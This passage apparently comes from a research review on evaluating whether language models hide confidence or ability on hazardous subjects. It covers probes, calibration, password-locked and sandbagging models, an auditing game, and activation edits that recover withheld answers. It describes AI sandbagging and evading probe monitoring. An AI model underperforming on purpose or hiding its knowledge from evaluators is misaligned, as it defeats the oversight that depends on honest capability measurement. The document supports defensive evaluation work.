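Suppose the probe scores some answers 2 and others −2, giving them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If 73% of the first group and 27% of the second are right, setting $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0$ corrects the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. Rescaling with a positive $a$ doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so it can improve ECE but not AUROC.

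The final test should use topics that the probe has not seen. Even a smaller overlap between training and test data can inflate the result. One of Wang's datasets had several questions about each company document. Splitting these questions at random, so that the same document could appear in both sets, raised AUROC by up to 0.03.

### Reading before or after the answer

A probe can read the model's activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, or it can read them at the answer. At the question, it can only predict whether the model is likely to get the question right, so if the model then gives five different answers, all five receive the same score. A probe that reads the answer can score them differently, which someone choosing among them would need.

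Probes usually distinguish correct from incorrect answers better when they read the answer as well as the question. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained probes on open-ended questions in French. For Qwen3 8B on one dataset, AUROC was 0.73 at the end of the question and 0.82 at the end of the answer. Over all answers in Wang's study, reading the answer raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.10 in every combination of three models and two datasets. For the forecasting model, by contrast, Sarfati and colleagues' probes already reached about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, which suggests that the model had largely settled on a forecast before it began to reason.

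A probe can also track a long answer as the model writes it. The probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reads the activations from each step of a reasoning trace and updates the predicted chance that the final answer will be right. An evaluator could use such a probe to look for the step in a hazardous protocol at which that chance falls, although the study did not test protocols.

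### Probes compared with output-based signals

Probes do not always beat signals taken from the model's output. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model whose confidence had not been suppressed. The probes read activations from the middle layer at the last token of the completed answer. Answer frequency, an output signal, is the share of sampled answers that agree.

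| Signal | ECE, raw | ECE, rescaled | Brier, raw | Brier, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Answer frequency | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |

Before rescaling, the probes and answer frequency had similar calibration errors. Platt scaling then helped the output-based signals more than the probes, and the four output-based signals tested finished with an ECE between 0.016 and 0.037. The linear probe finished with the highest ECE but the lowest Brier score. If every signal covered the same answers, the linear probe probably separated right answers from wrong ones best.

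Stated confidence shows the opposite pattern, with a very low rescaled ECE and the worst rescaled Brier score. Since even a constant signal can have an ECE of zero, an evaluator who ranked signals by rescaled ECE could choose the least informative one. Pooling datasets can also hide calibration errors. For output-based signals from three commercial models, rescaling reduced ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09 across all datasets combined, but ECE within individual datasets remained between 0.14 and 0.18.

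Repeated answers may be the better choice when an evaluator can collect them. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three signals on the same 842 questions.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Probe read before the answer | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
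| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |

Agreement separated right from wrong answers best despite having the worst ECE. The comparison slightly disadvantages the probes because the researchers had trained them to predict disagreement among the sampled answers rather than correctness. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) trained probes to predict correctness on six code-writing models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. These probes worked on all six models but did not consistently outperform the models' confidence signals.

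Probes are more useful for consistent errors, which agreement between samples cannot reveal. Wang asked three models roughly 6,100 questions from the FinQA dataset, which require calculations from financial filings, and sampled eight more answers where needed to measure agreement. Of the answers that all eight samples matched, 15% to 23% were wrong, depending on the model. The table shows how well different signals identified those errors. The output-based signals were token probabilities and the model's own true-or-false judgment of its answer.

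| Model | Best output-based signal, AUROC | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

These were ordinary errors by models with no incentive to hide their confidence. The practical gain was moderate. The 20% of Qwen's answers with the lowest probe scores contained 45% of its errors. Setting those answers aside would raise accuracy from about 70% to 79%, compared with 76% if the evaluator used the true-or-false verdict instead. On a second financial dataset, the probe did no better overall than a trained combination of the output-based signals.

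*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* had a less encouraging result on factual questions. Its probe, which read the activations just before the answer, was far better calibrated than stated confidence but did not detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently. The kind of error may explain the difference from Wang's probe, which had its largest advantage when a model found the right figures but used the wrong operation or sign. False facts may be harder to detect. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) cites earlier work which found that a model's internal states look the same when it retrieves a false fact as when it answers correctly. If this holds on hazardous subjects, a probe might detect a miscalculated quantity more often than a misremembered reagent.

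### What a good probe score shows

A probe can predict its training label almost perfectly and still predict correctness no better than chance. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Their probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. But the same probes had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53 when predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer.

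The models' stated confidence was also uninformative. The scores the researchers requested clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the error rates at the two ends were indistinguishable. The probes had detected corrupted input rather than correctness, so they don't show that the models knew which answers were right despite their uninformative scores. When one model reasoned at length, its accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%, while the probe's AUROC barely changed. An evaluator therefore has to train and test a probe on the outcome of interest, which here is whether the answer is right.

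Even a probe trained on the right outcome may only learn which topics are hard. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in one topic and 30 of 100 in another. A probe that detects only the topic gives all questions in the easier topic one high score and all questions in the harder topic one low score. Its AUROC is 0.81 over all 200 questions but 0.5 within either topic, so it cannot help identify which answers about a single hazardous subject are correct.

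Several controls can expose this kind of shortcut. In each, the evaluator repeats the whole procedure with something that should not contain the model's knowledge and checks how much of the probe's performance remains.

| Control | Possible explanation if it matches the probe | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled right/wrong labels | A mistake in the test procedure | Wang: AUROC about 0.5, as expected |
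| A randomly initialized copy of the model | Surface features of the text | Wang: AUROC 0.625 |
| Word frequencies in the question | Topic or wording | Ghosh and colleagues: as good as early-layer probes in 9 of 11 factual tests |
| Another model's activations | Difficulty common to many models | Ashuach and colleagues: often as good as the model's own |

The random network contains no information about finance, but its activations still carry information about the input text that a probe can use. Wang therefore uses 0.63 instead of 0.5 as the baseline, which makes an AUROC of 0.77 less impressive. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, probes at later layers did beat word frequencies, partly because they kept only the tests in which a probe at some layer had done so.

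The comparison with another model's activations is harder to interpret. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each of three models would answer a question correctly, using activations from that model or from one of the others. On mathematics, probes on another model's activations matched probes on the model's own. On factual questions, they did so for two of the three models. But the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones. A probe could therefore predict one model's correctness by detecting whether the other model knew the answer.

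To remove this overlap, the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none on mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found little sign of special self-knowledge. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right.

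For this control, an evaluator should include a model much weaker than the one under test. A model of similar ability may know the same hazardous facts, whereas a weak model's activations mostly reflect how difficult the question looks. The evaluator can also check whether the probe adds anything to signals that are easier to obtain. After Wang controlled for every other confidence measure, the probe's score still correlated with correctness on FinQA at 0.23 to 0.38.

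A probe must beat its controls to support the claim that the model has information about its own answers that it does not state. It doesn't have to beat them if the evaluator only wants to estimate how precisely a misuser could select answers, because any predictor that works on the hazardous questions will do. A successful text-only predictor would be more worrying than a successful probe, since a misuser could run it without access to the model's activations.

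### Transfer to hazardous topics

Few labelled questions exist on hazardous subjects. The public WMDP benchmark has only 3,668 (*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, 2026), and its multiple-choice format limits what a probe can learn about longer answers. Writing more questions takes experts, and a detailed answer key could be dangerous. An evaluator will therefore usually have to train the probe on harmless related topics, such as routine laboratory biology, and hope that it works on the hazardous ones.

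In the study of French questions, Kyriakou and colleagues applied their French-trained probe to other languages without retraining it, which gives some idea of what can go wrong. The table compares it with probes trained in each language, using Qwen3 8B's answers on the same dataset as before.

| Language of the questions | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, own-language probe | ECE, French probe | ECE, own-language probe |
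|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

When applied to Spanish, the French probe ranked answers almost as well as a Spanish probe, but its calibration error was nearly twice as large. The researchers suggest that calibration suffers when the model's accuracy differs between languages, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen's accuracy was 18% in both French and Spanish. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* similarly found that its probe's ranking transferred to mathematics problems but its probability scale did not.

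Sometimes the ranking fails as well. Wang trained probes on one financial dataset and tested them on the other, which lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probes typically did worse than the output-based signals available on the new dataset. Both datasets require calculations from company filings, so probes can transfer poorly even between subjects that look similar to a person. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found a related limit in models fine-tuned to predict their own accuracy. On more distant topics, the models' predictions tracked output consistency instead.

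An evaluator can estimate how much a probe's AUROC will drop on hazardous questions before using any of them. To do this, the evaluator trains the probe on several harmless topics, leaving out a different one each time, and measures how far AUROC falls on the omitted topic. The few hazardous labels are then better used for rescaling the probe's scores and testing them than for training. A few dozen labels may be enough for Platt scaling, but checking how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones takes several hundred.

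Some methods require no training. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, asked models to rate their answers from 0 to 9 and read the rating from several late layers instead of the final output alone. They averaged the layers' scores for each possible rating, converted the averages into probabilities and took the expected rating. Across four models, AUROC averaged over three datasets ranged from 0.62 to 0.71, slightly better than the alternatives they tested. The method needs an answer key only to check the result. But it reads activations while the model is producing its rating, so training that suppresses the rating could easily affect those activations too.

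### Probes after suppression training

Training a model to flatten its confidence might change the activations that a probe reads. In the simplest case, it would add the same vector $d$ to every activation on hazardous questions:

$$w \cdot (h + d) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot d$$

Every score then moves by the same amount, $w \cdot d$. If this is −2, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.35 and one of 0.40 becomes 0.08. The ranking stays intact and rescaling would restore the probabilities, but an evaluator looking at the average would conclude that the model had become ignorant. Low probe scores therefore don't prove ignorance, and the evaluator needs to check AUROC on labelled answers.

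Real training can do more damage. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used probes to read particular facts about a text from a model's activations and then continued training the model. Within 1,500 steps the probes were close to chance. The facts were still there, however. Dingeto ran the same texts through the earlier and later versions of the model and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones:

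$$h_{\text{old}} \approx M h_{\text{new}} + c$$

With this correction, the old probes recovered their performance in all nine cases. Fitting the map requires a copy of the model from before the training but no labels, which would be useful on hazardous subjects. These probes detect the content of a text, not whether an answer was right, so a correctness signal might behave differently.

Training can also remove a signal. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to make its activations easier to reconstruct from a text description. Newly trained probes could then no longer recover some of the facts, although the model predicted text as well as before. An evaluator can distinguish these possibilities by applying the original probe unchanged to the suppressed model, then training a new probe on that model's activations.

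| AUROC of the original probe | AUROC of the new probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Well above 0.5 | Well above 0.5 | The signal survived in a readable form |
| Near 0.5 | Well above 0.5 | The signal moved |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The signal is gone, weaker or in a form this probe cannot read |

Refitting is also the remedy in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which studies probes for harmful and dishonest behaviour and warns that an unchanged probe's score can fall during fine-tuning while the behaviour continues. Refitting a correctness probe has a further limitation, because the labels record whether the model's current answers are right. If the model also withholds right answers, the new probe will learn to predict when the model gives them rather than when it knows them.

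No published study appears to have tested a correctness probe before and after training that suppresses stated confidence. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) has the closest design, but it studied models' beliefs. It fitted probes to an unmodified model, checked that they generalized, and then applied them unchanged to fine-tuned versions. To test correctness probes the same way, researchers could train an open model to state 50% confidence on every question in one harmless domain, confirm that its accuracy had not changed, and compare the original, mapped and refitted probes.

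Miao and Ungar found that accuracy and stated confidence have nearly separate directions in a model's activations. This gives some reason to expect the correctness signal to survive training that flattens stated confidence, but the models they studied had not been trained that way. Testing this would require a second copy of the model, trained for as many steps on unrelated text, because ordinary training can also cause a probe fitted before it to fail.

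## Recovering performance and confidence by fine-tuning

Further training can damage a signal inside a model, but it can also bring out abilities that the model doesn't normally show. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) should first train it to answer as well as it can, and then train it to report how likely its answers are to be right. The order matters because confidence labels, like those for a probe, record only whether the model's current answers are right.

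The two jobs also need different data. To train answers, the evaluator supplies correct answers $y_i^*$ to questions $x_i$ and adjusts the model to minimize

$$-\sum_i \ln P(y_i^* \mid x_i)$$

which makes those answers more probable. To train confidence, the evaluator measures how often the model gets each question right, $a_i$, and adjusts the reported confidence $c_i$ to minimize

$$\sum_i (c_i - a_i)^2$$

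An expert or a stronger model can write the correct answer to a question, but finding the correct confidence requires testing the model itself, because two models can succeed at different rates on the same question.

### Password-locked models

If a model scores higher after fine-tuning, it may have had the ability all along or acquired it from the training. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, removed this ambiguity by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password, using the model's performance with the password as the benchmark for full success.

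On tasks with long answers, such as code or mathematics solutions, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, which the researchers suggest is because a written solution carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize. Since many tests of hazardous knowledge are multiple-choice, an evaluator may need a few hundred demonstrations.

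Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, worked less well. It raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below their performance with the password. An evaluator who lacks good demonstrations but can recognize a correct answer could use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability on the coding tasks but did worse on mathematics, where a locked model imitating a very weak one rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

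Evaluators may also have to train a model that knows more than they do. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) recovered most of a sandbagging model's ability by combining a weaker model's answers with reinforcement learning, but they recovered much less when the model could tell training from deployment.

### The auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked. In December 2025, by contrast, Taylor and colleagues published an auditing game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a blue team of evaluators had to work out which of five models were sandbagging. A red team prepared the models, some of which underperformed on certain tests. The others were benign, but the red team could give them harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

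In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes trained to detect deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and flagging all three benign models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.1. It then identified the sandbagger it had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly.

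Training on one correct demonstration of the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But benign models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Suppose one demonstration raises a model's score from 55% to 63%. The model may have been sandbagging, or it may have learned from the demonstration what kind of answer the test requires.

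This ambiguity matters less in a dangerous-capability evaluation than it did in the game, because the evaluator mainly wants to know what the model can do, and the score after training is the better estimate of that in either case. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the evaluation's own tasks to remove any sandbagging, even though they cannot reliably detect it.

Whether fine-tuning restores performance depends partly on the demonstrations. Performance on sandbagged tasks did not recover when the models were trained on tasks they had not sandbagged, or when they were trained not to refuse. Greenblatt and colleagues had found a similar limit. Demonstrations from one locked subject often unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password, but demonstrations from a subject that was never locked had little effect. An evaluator who trains only on routine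 laboratory biology, to avoid writing hazardous demonstrations, could therefore miss an ability that is hidden only on hazardous questions.

### Restoring answers without training

Hidden answers can also be restored by editing activations. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's average activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$, scaled to length 1. At a few selected layers, the researchers replaced the activation's coordinate along this direction with $t$, its average value in the honest state:

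$$h \mapsto h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t\,v$$

Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this edit closed 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning did about as well, and a random direction closed none of it.

Results from Qwen2.5-1.5B help explain why cruder edits often fail. Its coordinate was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved the coordinate from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for about 61% of the way, up to a value of roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Setting the coordinate to zero stopped short of that threshold and recovered only 26% of the gap.

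The edit inserts the same number for every question, so it carries no information about which option is right. The recovered accuracy must come from knowledge already stored in the model, which makes this stronger evidence of hidden ability than a gain from fine-tuning on many labelled answers. A direction found with grade-school science questions also recovered withheld answers on WMDP, so an evaluator might not need hazardous questions to find such a direction.

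However, the method needs an honest state to copy. The researchers could use the password, but an evaluator of an unknown model would first have to find some condition under which the model performs properly. Directions also failed to transfer between models that had learned to sandbag in different ways. The edit did not work on models with circuit-breaking, a safeguard that disrupts their activations at every step.

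Fine-tuning that works on password-locked models may not work on models that hide their abilities more robustly. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built test models that keep withholding answers under several elicitation methods, including some further training.

### What confidence training learns

Even models that answer honestly may state a confidence almost unrelated to their accuracy. Yax and colleagues gave ten open-weight models multiple-choice questions on medicine, general academic subjects and arithmetic, and asked for their chance of answering each one correctly before they answered it. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy averaged 0.04, although nobody had suppressed the models' confidence.

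The researchers then trained the models to predict their own accuracy. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and a linear readout that turned the final activations into a number between 0 and 1. The target was the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option. Training and test questions came from different categories, so a model trained on pharmacology might be tested on ophthalmology. The trained models' predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the test questions.

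Some of the improvement in correlation from 0.04 to 0.73 may come from the change of format, because the first figure is for percentages that the models wrote and the second is for numbers from the trained readout. The adapted models could also no longer answer questions, so an evaluator would have to run one alongside the original model to predict the original's accuracy.

What the predictions followed depended on how close the test questions were to the training data. Yax and colleagues compared accuracy with output consistency, which for a question with $M$ options they defined as

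$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads it evenly. The following invented questions show how far the two quantities can differ.

| Probabilities of the four options | Right option | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | First | 0.97 | 0.88 |
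| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | Second | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Any | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that had learned only to report its consistency would give the first two questions the same high confidence. Qwen3.5-9B did nearly this after training on medical questions, but not after training on arithmetic.

| Test questions for Qwen3.5-9B | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
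|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training set included harder multiplication and easy addition. The medical test topics were much less like the training topics. Models trained on arithmetic also made predictions that followed consistency when tested on medical or academic questions. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions shifted from accuracy towards consistency as the questions became less like the training data.

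The worst errors came on questions that a model reliably got wrong. On the four-option medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score expected from guessing. But its true accuracy was near zero on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

The models learned to follow consistency early in training. Their predictions matched accuracy on the training questions only later, and for medicine and the academic subjects this improvement did not extend to the test topics. When the researchers placed the readout halfway through the network, where it could not simply copy the output probabilities, the average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The predictions still followed consistency, but their close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

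An evaluator who trains a model's confidence on harmless biology and then applies it to hazardous biology will therefore probably get an estimate of output consistency, which repeated sampling measures directly. Fine-tuning is more useful when the evaluator has labelled questions similar to the hazardous ones, or when repeated sampling would cost too much.

### Training the written number

Other researchers have trained models to state a more informative confidence, which anyone reading the reply could use. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) collected ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The targets depended on an answer key, not only on whether the answers agreed. Before training, the model gave nearly every answer the highest confidence,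 which was ordinary overconfidence rather than suppression.

| Gemma 3 4B on new trivia questions | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% |
| Trained on questions with a correct majority answer | 0.509 | 49.6% |
| Trained on all questions | 0.774 | 49.7% |

The second row shows Cacioli's preregistered experiment. It excluded questions whose most common answer was wrong, which removed nearly all the low targets. The model could then do well in training by always stating high confidence, and it learned to do so. A developer who set the target to 50% for every hazardous question would presumably get a model that states about 50% just as uniformly.

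Cacioli then included all the questions, but made this change after seeing the failure, so the improvement needs replication. The new model almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers in the low-confidence group and 77.1% in the high-confidence group, so its stated confidence was badly calibrated but useful for choosing between answers. Accuracy also fell, which is a problem for an evaluator because the improved confidence applies to somewhat worse answers than the original model gave.

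Correctness probes can supply the training targets instead. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), Cacioli used LoRA to train eight models to state the confidence that a probe estimated from their activations. Before training, the models stated average confidences of about 95% to 99%, although probes on seven of them separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, confidence after training reached 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At around 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap, measured from the probabilities of the confidence tokens rather than the written number.

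Cacioli also swapped activations at the position where a model states its confidence. This changed the stated confidence but left 83% of the answers unchanged, whereas a swap in the middle of the question did no better than chance. This supports the view that the models had a usable signal that their reports didn't reflect. However, these models were overconfident in the ordinary way, and suppression training might interfere with the signal as well as the report.

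*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared several training targets for Qwen3-14B. The researchers replaced the confidence stated in the model's own written reasoning and answers, then trained the base version of the same model on the edited text. All the training questions came from one trivia dataset. The table gives averages over three other sets of factual questions.

| Confidence in the training text | ECE | AUROC |
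|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The model's original number | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Measured accuracy on the question | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Share of samples giving the same answer | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe score | 0.113 | 0.783 |

Training on the original numbers changed little, so the improvements came mainly from the new targets. Probe scores worked best, even though measured accuracy more precisely estimated how often the model would succeed on the training questions. The researchers suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking because its activations already contain it. If a question is harder or easier than the activations indicate, the model can only memorize that fact, which won't help with new questions.

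They tested this by separating the ranking from the numerical values. ECE on the other datasets was 0.145 with the probe's ranking and the values from measured accuracy, and 0.233 with the ranking from measured accuracy and the probe's values. Most of the advantage therefore came from the probe's better ranking. Like the probe, the trained models missed consistent errors. In a separate multiple-choice experiment, wrong answers that stayed the same under every order of the options received average confidences between 0.65 and 0.89.

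### Revealing a signal or teaching one

Suppose a model states 50% confidence on every hazardous question, and after fine-tuning its stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.75. The training may have revealed a signal the model already had, or the labels may have taught it one. When fine-tuning recovers correct answers, it is often easy to rule out that the training taught them, because one demonstration cannot contain the answers to hundreds of other questions. This is harder to rule out for confidence, because a model, like a probe, can rank answers better than chance just by learning which topics are difficult. If the questions cover ten topics, the model only has to learn ten success rates, which it can do from a few hundred labels.

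Whether fine-tuning recovers a confidence signal already in the model or teaches a new one affects the estimate of what a misuser could do. A misuser might reach an existing signal without fine-tuning, for example by repeated sampling. A taught signal depends on the evaluator's answer key, which most misusers won't have, so counting it could overstate the precision available to them. It would still matter for a well-resourced group with labelled questions and an open-weight model.

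*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* found that before any task-specific training, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence matched its uncertainty between answer options better than chance, and that LoRA improved the match. The training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing connection. But this comparison doesn't show whether stated confidence matched correctness, and an evaluator can't observe an initial match in a model whose stated confidence is flat.

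Fine-tuning on very few examples limits what a model can learn from the labels. By this standard, the evidence for hidden answers is much better than the evidence for hidden confidence. One demonstration could restore performance in the auditing game, whereas Cacioli's trivia experiment used 2,000 questions, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used 10,000 samples of reasoning, and Yax and colleagues trained each model on at least 80,000 examples, counting repeats. An evaluator could fine-tune on 16 labelled questions, then repeat with several other sets of 16, because one small set might be unrepresentative.

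A model can rely less on memorized success rates when it is tested on topics left out of training. *ConfTuner* (2025) trained models on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, to state their confidence more accurately, then tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets. The table shows AUROC for two of these models. Neither model's confidence had been suppressed.

| Questions | Llama, before | Llama, after | Ministral, before | Ministral, after |
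|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.586 | 0.720 | 0.517 | 0.752 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.556 | 0.682 | 0.506 | 0.752 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.554 | 0.652 | 0.518 | 0.702 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.535 | 0.552 | 0.518 | 0.612 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no reasoning) | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.535 | 0.500 |

There were substantial gains on trivia and mathematics without training on those datasets, which memorized topics do not easily explain. Llama gained very little on questions about common misconceptions, which may produce consistent errors. Ministral's confidence on StrategyQA fell to chance level, so an evaluator who tested only that dataset would have found no signal.

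The results from Yax and colleagues suggest that a single training run can both draw out a signal already in the model and teach it something new. The ability to report consistency appeared early and transferred to distant topics, as one would expect if the signal was already there. Knowledge of which questions the model gets right came later and did not transfer far beyond the training data, which fits with the labels having taught it.

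A control model that lacks the hazardous knowledge can show how much the labels achieve by themselves. For answers, the evaluator gives both models the same training and subtracts the control's gain in accuracy:

$$G = \Delta A_{\text{test}} - \Delta A_{\text{control}}$$

If the model under test rises from 30% to 58% and the control from 30% to 36%, $G$ is 28 − 6 = 22 percentage points. Subtracting the control's gain accounts for the kind of improvement the benign models showed in the auditing game. This assumes that the two models learn equally well from the same examples, so the control should be as similar as possible in size and design. The best control would be a version that the developer trained from the start without hazardous material. A model that had undergone unlearning would be a poor control because it might retain some of the hazardous knowledge.

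For confidence, the evaluator would train the control to predict whether the tested model's answers are right, using the same questions, answers and labels. If the control reaches an AUROC of 0.72 on new questions and the tested model reaches 0.75, the labels and the text can account for most of the result. If the control stays near 0.5, the tested model's result probably depends on information in the model that the labels and text don't provide.

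Shuffling the confidence targets is a weaker control. When Cacioli randomly reassigned them among the trivia questions, AUROC after training was 0.501, so practice with the format could not explain the improvement to 0.774. But shuffling also removes any information about which subjects are difficult, so this control can't distinguish a model that learned to recognize difficult subjects from one that learned to report a signal of its own.

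The size of the training set is another clue. In this invented example, two models end with almost the same AUROC on new topics but reach it differently.

| Labelled questions used in training | AUROC, signal mostly revealed | AUROC, signal mostly taught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 256 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1,024 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The early rise and plateau resemble Greenblatt and colleagues' results on coding, where extra demonstrations added little after the first few. A slow rise is harder to interpret, because a deeply suppressed signal could look like one that the fine-tuning taught. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. A fast rise could also mislead if the model had found a shortcut, such as question length.

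An evaluator could also train a LoRA adapter on one version of a model and attach it to another. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* reports that confidence adapters can transfer to later versions, provided each version keeps its own output layer. If the adapter's predictions change to match the later version's knowledge, the adapter is probably using a signal from the model, since it was not trained on labels for that version. To look for suppressed confidence, the evaluator could train the adapter on the model before safety training and attach it to the model afterwards, although the study did not test this.

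### How far the results on hidden answers carry over

Research on hidden answers gives some reason to think that fine-tuning could also restore hidden confidence. In both cases, the model may contain information that its output doesn't show, and Le and colleagues' results suggest that a fairly simple internal switch can separate that information from the output. But there are several reasons to expect confidence to be harder to restore than answers.

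Greenblatt and colleagues note that their password-locked models were explicitly trained to perform well with the password, which may make that performance easier to recover than a naturally hidden ability. Many models, by contrast, have never reported their confidence well. If a model's stated confidence was already close to useless before it was suppressed, removing the suppression would only restore that useless report. Further training could still make the stated confidence informative, but that would be an improvement on the original model rather than a recovery.

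False alarms are also a more serious problem for confidence than for performance. Benign models sometimes gave better answers after elicitation, but all ten ordinary models in Yax and colleagues' study gave better estimates of their accuracy after training. A large improvement is therefore normal even when nobody has suppressed a model's confidence. Evidence of suppression would still have to come from a matched comparison before training, and the improvement would indicate only what signal is available.

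Activation editing might be a cleaner test if the developer can supply a version of the model from before the suppression, or if the evaluator finds a prompt under which the model reports its confidence normally. The evaluator could set the relevant activation coordinate to the value it has when the model reports normally, then check whether stated confidence begins to separate right answers from wrong ones. The edit would be the same for every question, so it could not add information about which answers were right. It would work only if suppression acted as a switch on the report and left the underlying signal intact.

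The experiment suggested for probes, which trains an open model to state 50% confidence throughout one harmless subject, could also test fine-tuning if researchers added a password. They would first train the model to report its confidence well, then train it to do so only when the prompt contains the password and to state 50% otherwise. The AUROC with the password would show how much fine-tuning could hope to recover without it. No published study appears to have built a model like this.

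## Using the estimates in a capability threshold decision

When a developer decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, its only evidence about calibration may be experts' impressions. Those impressions can influence the decision. In 2026, Anthropic placed each of its Mythos models below its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Experts had found all of them poorly calibrated in some respect, and for one model Anthropic listed poor calibration among its main reasons for the decision.

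### The Mythos judgments

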